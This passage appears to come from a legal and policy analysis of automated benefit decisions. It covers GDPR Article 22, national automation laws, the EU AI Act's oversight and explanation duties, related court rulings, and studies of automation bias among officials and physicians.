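The figure of 98 confirmations is of limited use for the EU test, because the finding in SCHUFA concerned what happened after a low score, not how often the bank agreed with scores in general. Three offices could each confirm 98 of 100 scores and still refuse different shares of low-scoring applicants. If 40 scores point to refusal and the official grants two of those applications, she refuses 38 out of 40, or 95 per cent, which is close to "almost all cases". If only 10 scores point to refusal and she grants two of those applications, the share is 80 per cent, and it is harder to claim that a low score settles the matter. If both of her overrides are refusals of people with good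 scores, every low score leads to a refusal.

A high share also does not prove that she relied on the score, because she might have refused the same people without seeing it. But that is hard to believe if she spends two minutes on each case, unless the files are very short. At 250 words a minute, reading one page would take about the full two minutes and leave her no time to think.

If 95 per cent of low scores end in refusal after a two-minute look, the municipality is likely to have difficulty complying with Article 22. On the broad reading of SCHUFA, the score is itself the decision because it determines the outcome. On the narrow reading, a court would ask whether the official made her own decision, which is close to the British test.

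Under the ICO's criteria, the two overrides suggest that the official has some authority to depart from the score. That authority would be less certain if each override led to an inquiry, as planned for Nevada's unemployment appeals. The numbers do not show whether she understands the model. The main question is whether she has time to take account of the relevant data. Two minutes is enough if an applicant has not sent a doctor's certificate. But Parent A's file contains a hospital statement, a description of the nights and an argument about the purpose of the statute, and nobody can weigh all of that in the same time.

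Because the criteria apply to each decision, an official can be meaningfully involved in one case and not in the next. Two minutes per file may also be only an average. If she spends 30 seconds on each of 80 routine files, a two-minute average across all 100 leaves eight minutes for each of the other 20. The average therefore cannot show whether a human considered Parent A's application, and the municipality would need a record for that file.

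Parent A's refusal probably counts as solely automated under both tests. If so, it is unlawful in the EU unless a law authorises it. In the UK, the municipality must show that it met the conditions for using health data and offered the safeguards. A well-reasoned letter would not change either result, because both tests concern whether a human judged the case, not how good the justification is. If the official had spent an hour on the file and made up her own mind, these rules would not apply, though others would, including some in the EU's AI Act.

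### Which decisions may a machine make alone?

If a municipality in the EU cannot show that a human made a decision, it needs a law that permits automation. Countries differ in how much automation they allow. Since 2017, Germany has had a general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

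Section 35a might not require a human to decide Parent A's case, although it appears to. A German authority has a margin of assessment only where the courts leave the evaluation to it. Most vague terms in statutes do not create one, because judges interpret those terms themselves. If "serious" is one of those terms, section 35a does not rule out automation, however hard the word is to apply.

For social benefits in Germany, a separate provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, permits full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automatic procedure would not capture. This suits Parent A better, since the description of the nights is such a fact. But somebody has to notice it, and if the authority leaves the sorting to the program, the program determines whether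 an official handles Parent A's case.

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a decision if the case needs no individual assessment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes a model that learns its criteria from old cases. An applicant who receives a refusal must be able to request a free review by a human. A Finnish official could thus decide whether an illness is serious, before any machine had suggested an answer, and leave the calculation and the letter to a program.

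The Austrian government wants to go further and let authorities issue binding decisions without a human reviewing the outcome. Its bill would add a section 18a to the country's General Administrative Procedure Act. epicenter.works, a digital-rights organisation that campaigns against the bill, objects that it treats large language models like older rule-based software. The bill largely leaves the choice of which proceedings qualify to regulations issued, depending on the subject, by a federal minister, a state government or one of about 2,092 municipal councils. It does not exclude asylum or social assistance.

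The bill requires traceability, a testing phase, the ability to intervene and continuing checks. People would have two weeks to challenge a decision, and the authority could revoke it on its own initiative for up to two months. Since SCHUFA, a national law of this kind must also give people at least the right to human intervention. The bill could meet that requirement if an official reconsiders every challenged decision on its merits. However, two weeks is a short time to discover that a fluent letter relies on an invented fact.

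According to epicenter.works, Austrian courts have long held that an automated decision counts as an act of the state only if an official retains "decisive influence" over it. An official who approves the rules of a simple program influences every result in a way that others can trace. It is much less clear what an official would have to do to have such influence over a language model.

Epicenter.works also cites a British asylum case from July 2026 as a warning against full automation. A judge found that the Home Office had refused a woman's claim by citing a policy document that apparently never existed, and suggested that an AI system had probably invented it. If an official signed that refusal, the case is at least as much a warning about hybrid decisions, because the signature did not prevent the error. The Austrian government introduced its proposal in March 2026. In September it was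 a government bill awaiting debate in parliament's Constitutional Affairs Committee.

American federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22, but it reserves some benefit decisions for civil servants. Under the Food and Nutrition Act, the state employees who certify households for food assistance must work under merit-system standards, which require the state to hire and promote them for their qualifications. Federal rules let a state's agency for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, delegate eligibility decisions only to government agencies that apply such standards. These rules mainly prevent states from handing the decisions to private contractors. They don't specify how much of a file the civil servant must read, so one who confirmed 98 of 100 scores at two minutes each could satisfy the staffing rule for food assistance.

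## What duties apply once a human makes the final decision?

Suppose Parent A's caseworker sees the 30 per cent score, spends an hour on the file and decides to refuse. She made the decision herself, so Article 22 does not apply, and Parent A loses the rights attached to it, including the right to have a human reconsider. Yet the score may have influenced her more than she realises. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe this gap in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. On a common reading, Article 22 did not apply if a human's role guaranteed a check of the individual case, so it did not cover officials who made the check but relied too heavily on the machine.

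Ordinary administrative law still protects Parent A, because the rights to reasons, a hearing and an appeal do not depend on how the municipality prepared the decision. But these rights do not clearly oblige anyone to train the caseworker to use the model, or to tell Parent A that a score existed. The EU's AI Act imposes both duties, at least for some systems.

### Which systems does the AI Act cover?

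Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by purpose, and a human signature on the decision does not take a system off the list. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Compensation for a parent's lost earnings very probably qualifies as such a benefit.

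A listed system is exempt if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. This exception might cover a tool that sorts incoming post, but it never covers systems that profile people, such as a model that scores Parent A on diagnosis, age and income.

It is less clear whether the duties apply to rule engines such as Avola. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the definition of an AI system requires it to infer its outputs from its input. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only execute rules written by people. A municipality could argue that Avola is such a program and that none of the duties apply. But the 2026 amendments added an annex that names expert systems among the types of AI, so the legislators evidently thought that some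 of them qualify.

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the municipality buys the scoring model, the supplier is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. If the municipality builds the model itself, it is both. The caseworker is neither, since she uses the model on the municipality's behalf.

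### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly a duty of the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for malfunctions;
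- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 only requires the provider to make all this possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require the overseer to override anything or to spend a minimum time on a file. The official who confirmed 98 of 100 proposals, at two minutes each, may have been using a system that met every item on the list.

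Automation bias exposes a weakness in this division of duties. A provider can display a warning or make the score less prominent, but it does not set the caseload. If officials accept scores because they have two minutes for each file, the cause lies with the municipality, which Article 14 barely addresses. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that nobody has yet defined when oversight is effective, or when an overseer knows enough about a system's limits. Inspectors can check that the warning exists, but they have no agreed way to check whether an official remains aware of her own bias. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued guidance on Article 14.

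### What the municipality must do

The municipality's own duties begin with the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A caseworker could reasonably argue that support includes enough time, though the article does not mention time and lets deployers organise their own resources.

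The same article requires the municipality to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. To the extent that the municipality controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The municipality must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU's database.

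If the municipality controls the system's automatic logs, it must also keep them for at least six months. A log showing when the caseworker saw the score and when she confirmed the refusal would be valuable evidence in a dispute about whether she judged the case. Six months is short for that purpose, because a case can easily take longer to get through an appeal board and reach a court.

The duty to inform people would benefit Parent A most directly. Deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Unlike Article 22, this duty applies even if the caseworker studied the file for an hour. It provides some of the disclosure that Galetta and Hofmann want, but does not require the municipality to name the databases it used.

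Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must include the intended use, how often and for how long the authority will use the system, the people affected, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what the authority will do if a risk materialises. The authority must update the assessment when circumstances change.

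The EU's AI Office must develop a questionnaire for these assessments, and the 2026 amendments let the municipality refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work, but it may also encourage officials to treat the assessment as a formality. In the Dutch assessment of Avola, the municipality described its errors as too marginal to count, and officials could easily give a similar answer in a questionnaire. The assessment also concerns the system as a whole, so Parent A could not learn anything from it about their own refusal.

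### The right to an explanation

Parent A can ask the municipality to explain that refusal. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The only Annex III systems excluded are those used as safety components in critical infrastructure. The municipality must give the explanation even if only the supplier understands the model, so it needs a contract that obliges the supplier to help.

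In Denmark, the reasons given for a decision already have to cover its main elements. The new part is explaining the system's role. To be useful, the authority might tell Parent A that a model rated the application at 30 per cent on the basis of diagnosis, age and income, that the caseworker saw this figure before she opened the hospital statement, and that the model did not take the nights into account. Parent A could then argue on appeal that the score had prejudiced the caseworker's reading of the statement.

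How much the output must have influenced the decision is disputed. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, but the Act's explanatory recital refers to decisions based predominantly on it. If the recital governs, the caseworker who weighed everything for an hour may owe Parent A no explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a wider reading, which covers any use that is by its nature likely to influence the outcome substantially. They argue that the legislators deliberately made Article 86 broader than Article 22, and that after SCHUFA it would add almost nothing if it required the same degree of reliance. Wendehorst is not neutral, since she had campaigned for such a right in an earlier opinion. The argument is still sound, because a right limited to decisions that the machine dominated would leave open the gap that Article 86 was supposed to close.

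If the provider's system is high-risk, the municipality cannot refuse to give an explanation by claiming that it used its output only for preparatory work.

### When the duties start

Parent A's municipality has more than a year before the first of these duties takes full effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late. This law is separate from the pending proposal on Article 22.

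| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | A system that people can understand, override and stop | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs, information for those affected | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Deployer (public bodies and some private ones) | Impact assessment before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explanation on request | 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

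These dates are for Annex III systems. A system already in service by December 2027 stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The date of entry into service is the date when the first unit of a model entered service. A municipality could therefore adopt an unchanged model in 2029 that a neighbouring one had used since 2027, and still have until August 2030 to comply. It is unclear whether regular retraining, as in the split caseload, counts as a significant design change.

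The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 (Stanciu 2025, *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*). But they did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The transitional rule also exempts operators of older high-risk systems from the Act generally, apart from its prohibitions, and every system in use today counts as older. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation therefore exists, but hardly anyone has to give one yet. A court might instead hold that the list in Annex III is clear enough to apply now. Until a court decides, Parent A would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

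### What courts have required

Administrative courts began ruling on these duties before the AI Act took effect. Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, developed its principles in disputes over a 2015 school reform. Under the reform, the education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts across the country. Teachers complained that the program had sent them to distant provinces, or to a type of school they had not asked for, while colleagues with lower rankings got better places.

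In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court welcomed automation for large, standardised procedures but allowed the teachers' appeal and set aside the contested postings. It required every aspect of the program to be knowable and open to review by judges, including who wrote it, how it reached its results, what priorities it applied and which data it used. Because nobody could establish how the program had distributed the posts, the court found the procedure invalid without requiring the teachers to prove where the error lay.

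Judgment 8472 of December 2019 came from an appeal by the ministry. The court below had held that a program could never replace an official's judgment. The Council of State thought this went too far and accepted that authorities could use algorithms even where they have discretion, but it still rejected the appeal. It set out three principles:

- People must be able to know that an automated process exists and receive meaningful information about its logic.
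- The procedure must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated result.
- The authority must prevent discrimination by correcting inaccurate data and reducing the risk of error.

Suppliers could not keep the program secret, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency this requires. An Italian authority therefore could not plead trade secrecy, the defence SCHUFA had used.

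These judgments concerned a program that had left officials almost nothing to do, so they do not settle how closely an official must examine a recommendation. "Capable of refuting" also describes a procedure rather than what happened in an individual case, so a caseworker who confirms a score within a minute may still be capable of refuting it in theory. The first principle helps Parent A more because it applies however diligent the caseworker was.

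The Dutch Supreme Court took a similar position in 2018 in a dispute about the taxable value of a house. Its rule covers decisions that result "wholly or partly" from an automated process, so it includes hybrid decisions. The authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind such a decision open to inspection, because otherwise the citizen cannot argue on equal terms.

Italy has since passed Law 132/2025, which took effect in October 2025. Article 14 lets public authorities use AI only to support their decisions. They must ensure that people can know how the AI works and trace its use, and must respect the decision-making power of the person who remains "solely responsible" for the decision. They must also train their staff, but get no additional money to do so.

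Two judgments from outside Europe point in opposite directions. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of a Canadian work permit, arguing among other things that the immigration department had relied on Chinook, a program that gathers and displays information from applications. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. It asked only whether the refusal was reasonable on the record, since anything else would "elevate process over substance", and dismissed the case. This approach is close to Olsen and colleagues' view that the justification is what counts. It is less reassuring when the software selects which facts the officer sees, because the record may then look complete to both the officer and the court even if relevant facts are missing.

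In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that a tax official had generated with a template system. The letter appeared to tell Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office later demanded further interest. The court ruled against him by two to one, holding that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion.

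Requiring a human mind protected the authority here, not the citizen. If a program sent Parent A a letter granting the compensation and no caseworker had considered the file, a municipality under the same rule could argue that it had granted nothing. The dissenting judge thought the law should not let an authority disown its letters in this way, since computers now commonly produce them. His approach seems fairer, at least where someone has reasonably relied on the letter. A court can require a human to judge a case before the authority refuses it, without letting the authority benefit from its own failure to involve one.

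### Who answers for a wrong decision?

If the refusal is wrong, Parent A's case is against the municipality. An appeal board can change the decision or send it back, and Parent A does not have to prove whether the caseworker, the model or a database caused the error. To this extent, Olsen and colleagues are right that the authority remains fully responsible however it produced the draft. In the British asylum judgment of July 2026, for example, the judge did not have to establish which tool had produced a non-existent policy before faulting the Home Office for citing it.

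Compensation is harder to get. Under the GDPR, the municipality may be liable for damage caused by unlawful processing of personal data, such as the use of an outdated hospital statement. National rules on public liability vary, and many require fault. The AI Act allows fines, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, and Parent A would not receive the money. Anyone can complain to the body that supervises AI systems, though Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt whether this complaint should be called a legal remedy.

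Parent A is unlikely to recover anything from the supplier. Article 14 binds the supplier, but a breach does not by itself entitle Parent A to the benefit. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software from December 2026, compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongly refused payment. The municipality can sue under its contract if the model was defective. The 2026 amendments allow fines on a provider that fails to sign the written agreement the Act requires with the companies supplying its components. That agreement could help the municipality trace a fault, but only if the provider has to share what it learns.

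The official's position is less certain than either of these. In Germany, the state normally pays for an official's breach of duty and can recover the money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Article 28 of Italy's constitution makes officials directly liable for violating people's rights but extends civil liability to the state. The phrase "solely responsible" in Law 132/2025 therefore does not free the authority from paying. Italian administrative law also uses "responsible" for the official in charge of a procedure, so the phrase may only mean that a person, not a program, must be in charge. But a manager could read it literally and blame the official who signed the decision.

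That invitation is the serious objection to the claim that the authority stays fully responsible. The claim describes only the municipality's relationship with Parent A. The municipality can still pay the compensation and then discipline the caseworker for not noticing the error. Training can make this easier, because once an official has been warned about automation bias, her employer can blame the next error on her failure to heed the warning, even if nobody gave her the means to do so.

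Whether the official deserves blame depends on what she could control. If the new hospital statement was in the file and she had an hour to read it but never opened it, she is responsible for the mistake. If the model gives too little weight to a rare diagnosis and nothing in the file reveals this, she could not have known, and whoever tested and approved the model is responsible. The most common case may be the one in between, where the evidence was in the file but she had no time to read it. An official with 100 files to decide in a working day of seven and a half hours has four and a half minutes for each. Spending an hour on each would take more than 13 working days. Whoever gave her only one day limited how much she could read, and should answer for what she missed.

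The AI Act partly supports this allocation. It places the duties of oversight on the provider and the deployer, not on the official personally, and from December 2027 a caseworker could cite the requirement of competence, authority and support in her defence. But the amended Article 4 requires the municipality only to take measures to improve staff's understanding of AI, not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The municipality could therefore meet this general training duty even if the caseworker did not understand the score. Article 26 is stricter because it requires "necessary" competence, and a court would have to decide whether a municipality that assigned her anyway had complied with it.

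## How do officials behave when a machine advises them?

A caseworker may have the competence, authority and time that the AI Act calls for and still give a machine's score too much or too little weight. Researchers have studied how police officers, child-protection staff, judges and university admissions officers use advice from machines, but they have seldom studied the people who decide benefit claims.

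De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide automation bias into errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Parent A's caseworker makes an error of commission if she follows a 30 per cent score and refuses, although the hospital statement predicts two years of illness. She makes an error of omission if her draft leaves out that statement and she misses this because a checking program raised no alert.

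Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it when it doesn't. A caseworker who thinks parents exaggerate might accept the 30 per cent score at once but dismiss a score of 80 per cent as a quirk of the model. She would look independent because she overrode the system quite often, even though she accepted only the scores that matched her suspicions.

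A caseworker may agree with a model because both are right, so agreement alone does not show automation bias. To detect the bias, researchers need to test cases where the advice is wrong or conflicts with other evidence. They also need to know what people decide without the advice, or with the same advice from a human.

### Why an official might follow a score

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may follow incorrect advice from a machine because they overlook signs of an error or because they consider the system better than their own judgement. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this automation bias, which appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

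Workload makes shortcuts more attractive. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that people may rubber-stamp a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI-assisted pathology, participants' final judgements moved closer to the system's advice under time pressure. Those who reported more professional experience relied on the advice less, which protects against bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice.

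Officials may also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl which implies that people can shift blame for a bad outcome more easily if they delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. The effect on a caseworker can be large even if she reads the file carefully. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the recommended refusal is wrong, and that her manager would blame her three times as heavily for a mistaken override as for a mistaken confirmation. Counting the blame for a mistaken confirmation as 1, her expected blame is:

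- if she overrides: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
- if she confirms: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The official protects herself by confirming a refusal that she believes is probably wrong. She would override it only if she were more than 75 per cent sure it was wrong. Her judgement of the case is sound, so a course on automation bias would not help.

*Computer Says No* also reports that people examine decisions more thoroughly when they feel accountable for them. This fits the example if we distinguish accountability for every decision from accountability for overrides alone. A caseworker who must justify every decision has a reason to read the file, but if she must justify only her overrides, she has a reason to accept the system's advice. Nevada's plan to investigate each disagreement between a referee and the system would have given referees the same reason to accept its advice.

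Unlike all of these, prior belief can lead an official either to accept the machine's advice or to reject it. Most people look harder for mistakes in a conclusion they dislike. The caseworker who suspects exaggeration sees no reason to check a low score for errors, but a high one seems odd to her, so she looks for an explanation.

### Experiments with citizens, civil servants and police

The best-known experiments in public administration predate today's language models and test how people respond to simple predictions. In three Dutch experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published in 2023, participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert in an experiment with 605 people and in another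 with 904, which suggests that they did not defer to advice just because it came from a machine.

That result does not rule out excessive deference to algorithms, because people who defer too much to both algorithms and experts would produce the same finding. A municipality would still have a problem if its caseworkers accepted an algorithm's scores as readily as they accept a doctor's opinion.

The experiment with 904 participants also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice. This pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the study followed soon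 after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. The clearest evidence of selective adherence in these studies therefore comes from ordinary citizens, not officials.

Police officers did show something similar. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They varied whether the recommendation matched the officer's intuitive judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their judgement, and the explanations had no effect on trust. A 2023 summary by ALGOPOL, the research project behind the study, adds that officers kept to their own view even when the system prompted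 them otherwise (*New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment*).

Whether this is a fault depends on how accurate the officers are compared with the machine. Suppose an officer is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, the machine is right in 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The officer is right and the machine wrong in 18 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the officer is therefore right about 69 per cent of the time and should usually ignore the machine. If the accuracies were reversed, the same behaviour would be a mistake. Selten and colleagues recognise that officers' discretion can correct faulty recommendations, but also that a system cannot correct officers who follow its recommendations only when they already agree with them.

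Explanations did not solve the problem in a later study either. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, picture and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and lay people. The combined explanations increased the former officers' trust in the system but did not lead to better decisions. Adding explanations to a system may therefore make officials trust its scores more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

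### Child-protection staff who saw wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions that researchers could not ethically have arranged. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of neglect or abuse, meaning send someone to investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20 based on administrative records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the system labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

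For a time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared both sets with the staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The staff paid attention to the tool but didn't always follow it. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that the correct model would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of such cases. They investigated only 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory on screen, and 57 per cent of those given that label by mistake.

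They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. When the displayed score was too high, investigation rates differed clearly only at the top of the scale. This may be because child protection workers fear missing an endangered child more than making an unnecessary visit. Benefits officials might instead be more afraid of paying someone who does not qualify than of refusing someone, and might then accept a wrongly low score more readily.

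De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the original call and see the correct records, which the fault had not affected, and that they had learned to decide without a score. It is not known whether new staff who had never worked without the tool would do as well, which matters for any authority that plans to use a system for decades.

The study is a limited test of human judgement. It examined past decisions and could not vary the working conditions, and the "correct" score was only what the model should have displayed, not the truth about the child. Many of the errors were also small. But the staff were trained and handling real reports, and they had to go to a supervisor to reject the strongest recommendations.

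Discretion can also introduce bias. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that set a default for judges based on a risk score. Judges more often overrode the default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates, which staff narrowed to 9 per cent. A right to override therefore helps some people and harms others, depending on what the officials believe.

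### The admissions experiment

Until recently, field studies mostly compared offices before and after they introduced a tool. Lee and colleagues instead randomised which of two scores admissions officers saw for each applicant in a selective American university's 2021–22 admissions round. The scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, came from two models trained on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants different scores. If officers relied on the scores, seeing the higher of an applicant's two scores should have made them more likely to admit that applicant.

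In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the admission rate rose by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21; 95 per cent confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1 points). They conclude that the data rule out a substantial effect. But only about 4 per cent of the applicants with differing scores were admitted, so an increase of one percentage point, which is within the interval, would mean roughly a quarter more admissions. The experiment rules out strong deference, but not an influence that would matter a good deal to borderline applicants.

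It also cannot show why the effect was so small. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but disregarded modest differences. Lee and colleagues say the result doesn't prove that the officers were doing the checking that human oversight assumes. They also note that the university presented the score as a rough signal for allocating attention, never as a recommendation or a threshold. Officers had essays and recommendation letters to read as well. The score was therefore a different kind of advice from a proposed refusal with a "confirm" button.

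De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why research in different fields reaches such different results. Most evidence of automation bias comes from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where the person could in principle establish the facts. Distrust of algorithms appears more in predictions of human behaviour, where everybody knows that mistakes are unavoidable. Parent A's case involves both a fact, the hospital's diagnosis, and a prediction of how long the illness will last. It also requires a judgement about whether such an illness counts as "serious", which is unlike any judgement a pilot has to make.

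### Jobseekers in Poland

The Polish case is closer to an ordinary benefits office. From 2014, Poland's labour offices had to assign each unemployed person to one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. An official interviewed the jobseeker and recorded the answers. A program combined these with data such as age, sex, education and disability to calculate how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. People in the third profile, rated furthest from employment, lost access to most of the usual support.

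Formally, the program only advised, and officials could change a profile that seemed wrong. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. It attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective, all pressures described above.

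However, the 0.58 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much judgement officials exercised, because they also recorded the interview answers that the program scored. An official who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different answer from the list, and the result would have appeared in the statistics as the program's classification, accepted without change. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. If the same happened in Polish labour offices, officials had more influence than the figure suggests, but they used it where neither the jobseeker nor an appeal body could see it.

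Either the official accepted nearly everything the program produced, or the official changed the facts to reach the desired result, and neither is good for the jobseeker. Changing the facts may have helped some jobseekers, but it left an inaccurate record of what they had said.

In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that the government should have set out in a statute, not a ministerial regulation, which data it would use for profiling. The government abolished the profiles in 2019, but not because of how officials had used them.

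### Suspects in Durham

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, gave its custody officers forecasts from the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which put each arrested person in one of three groups: likely to commit a serious offence within two years, likely to commit only a less serious one, or unlikely to offend. Officers used the forecast when considering suspects for Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution by completing a contract that addressed the causes of their offending. Checkpoint was meant for people in the middle group.

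*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains how the force and researchers from Cambridge built the tool. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Most of its 34 predictors concerned the suspect's criminal history, but others included age, sex and postcode. Critics objected to postcode in particular, because it could make where someone lived a reason to treat them as dangerous.

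The designers thought it worse to underestimate a dangerous person than to overestimate a harmless one, so they set the model to overestimate risk. That choice is defensible, but it means that an officer who accepts every high-risk forecast will exclude people from Checkpoint who belonged there. The officer is supposed to correct for this, but has a strong personal reason not to. If a suspect labelled high-risk goes on to hurt someone, the officer who ignored the label will have to explain why, whereas nobody will ask about a suspect who went to court unnecessarily.

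Durham's officers had information that HART lacked. The tool used only the force's own records, so it could not take account of offences committed elsewhere or what a suspect said in the custody suite. In Allegheny County, such independent information seems to have helped staff notice errors. Durham's officers needed it to use the forecast well, but the case does not show whether they did, because nobody appears to have published how often they departed from the forecast. The force has since stopped using the tool.

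### When the advice is a draft with citations

A language model gives an official a draft with reasons and references to sources, rather than just a number. These let the official check the advice, but they may also make checking seem unnecessary. Hardly any published experiments have tested this on officials, so the best evidence comes from medicine.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw a language model's answer and the passages it cited from medical literature, and rated whether each passage supported the model's answer. After that, they could keep or change their own answer. This produced 736 pairs of initial and final answers.

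Their average accuracy rose, but for reliance the revealing cases are those in which the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right. The results differed sharply according to whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the model:

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
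| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When citations seemed to support the advice, physicians made better use of good advice but resisted bad advice much less. In 15 of 23 cases, a physician who had been right switched to a wrong answer that appeared to have a source. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

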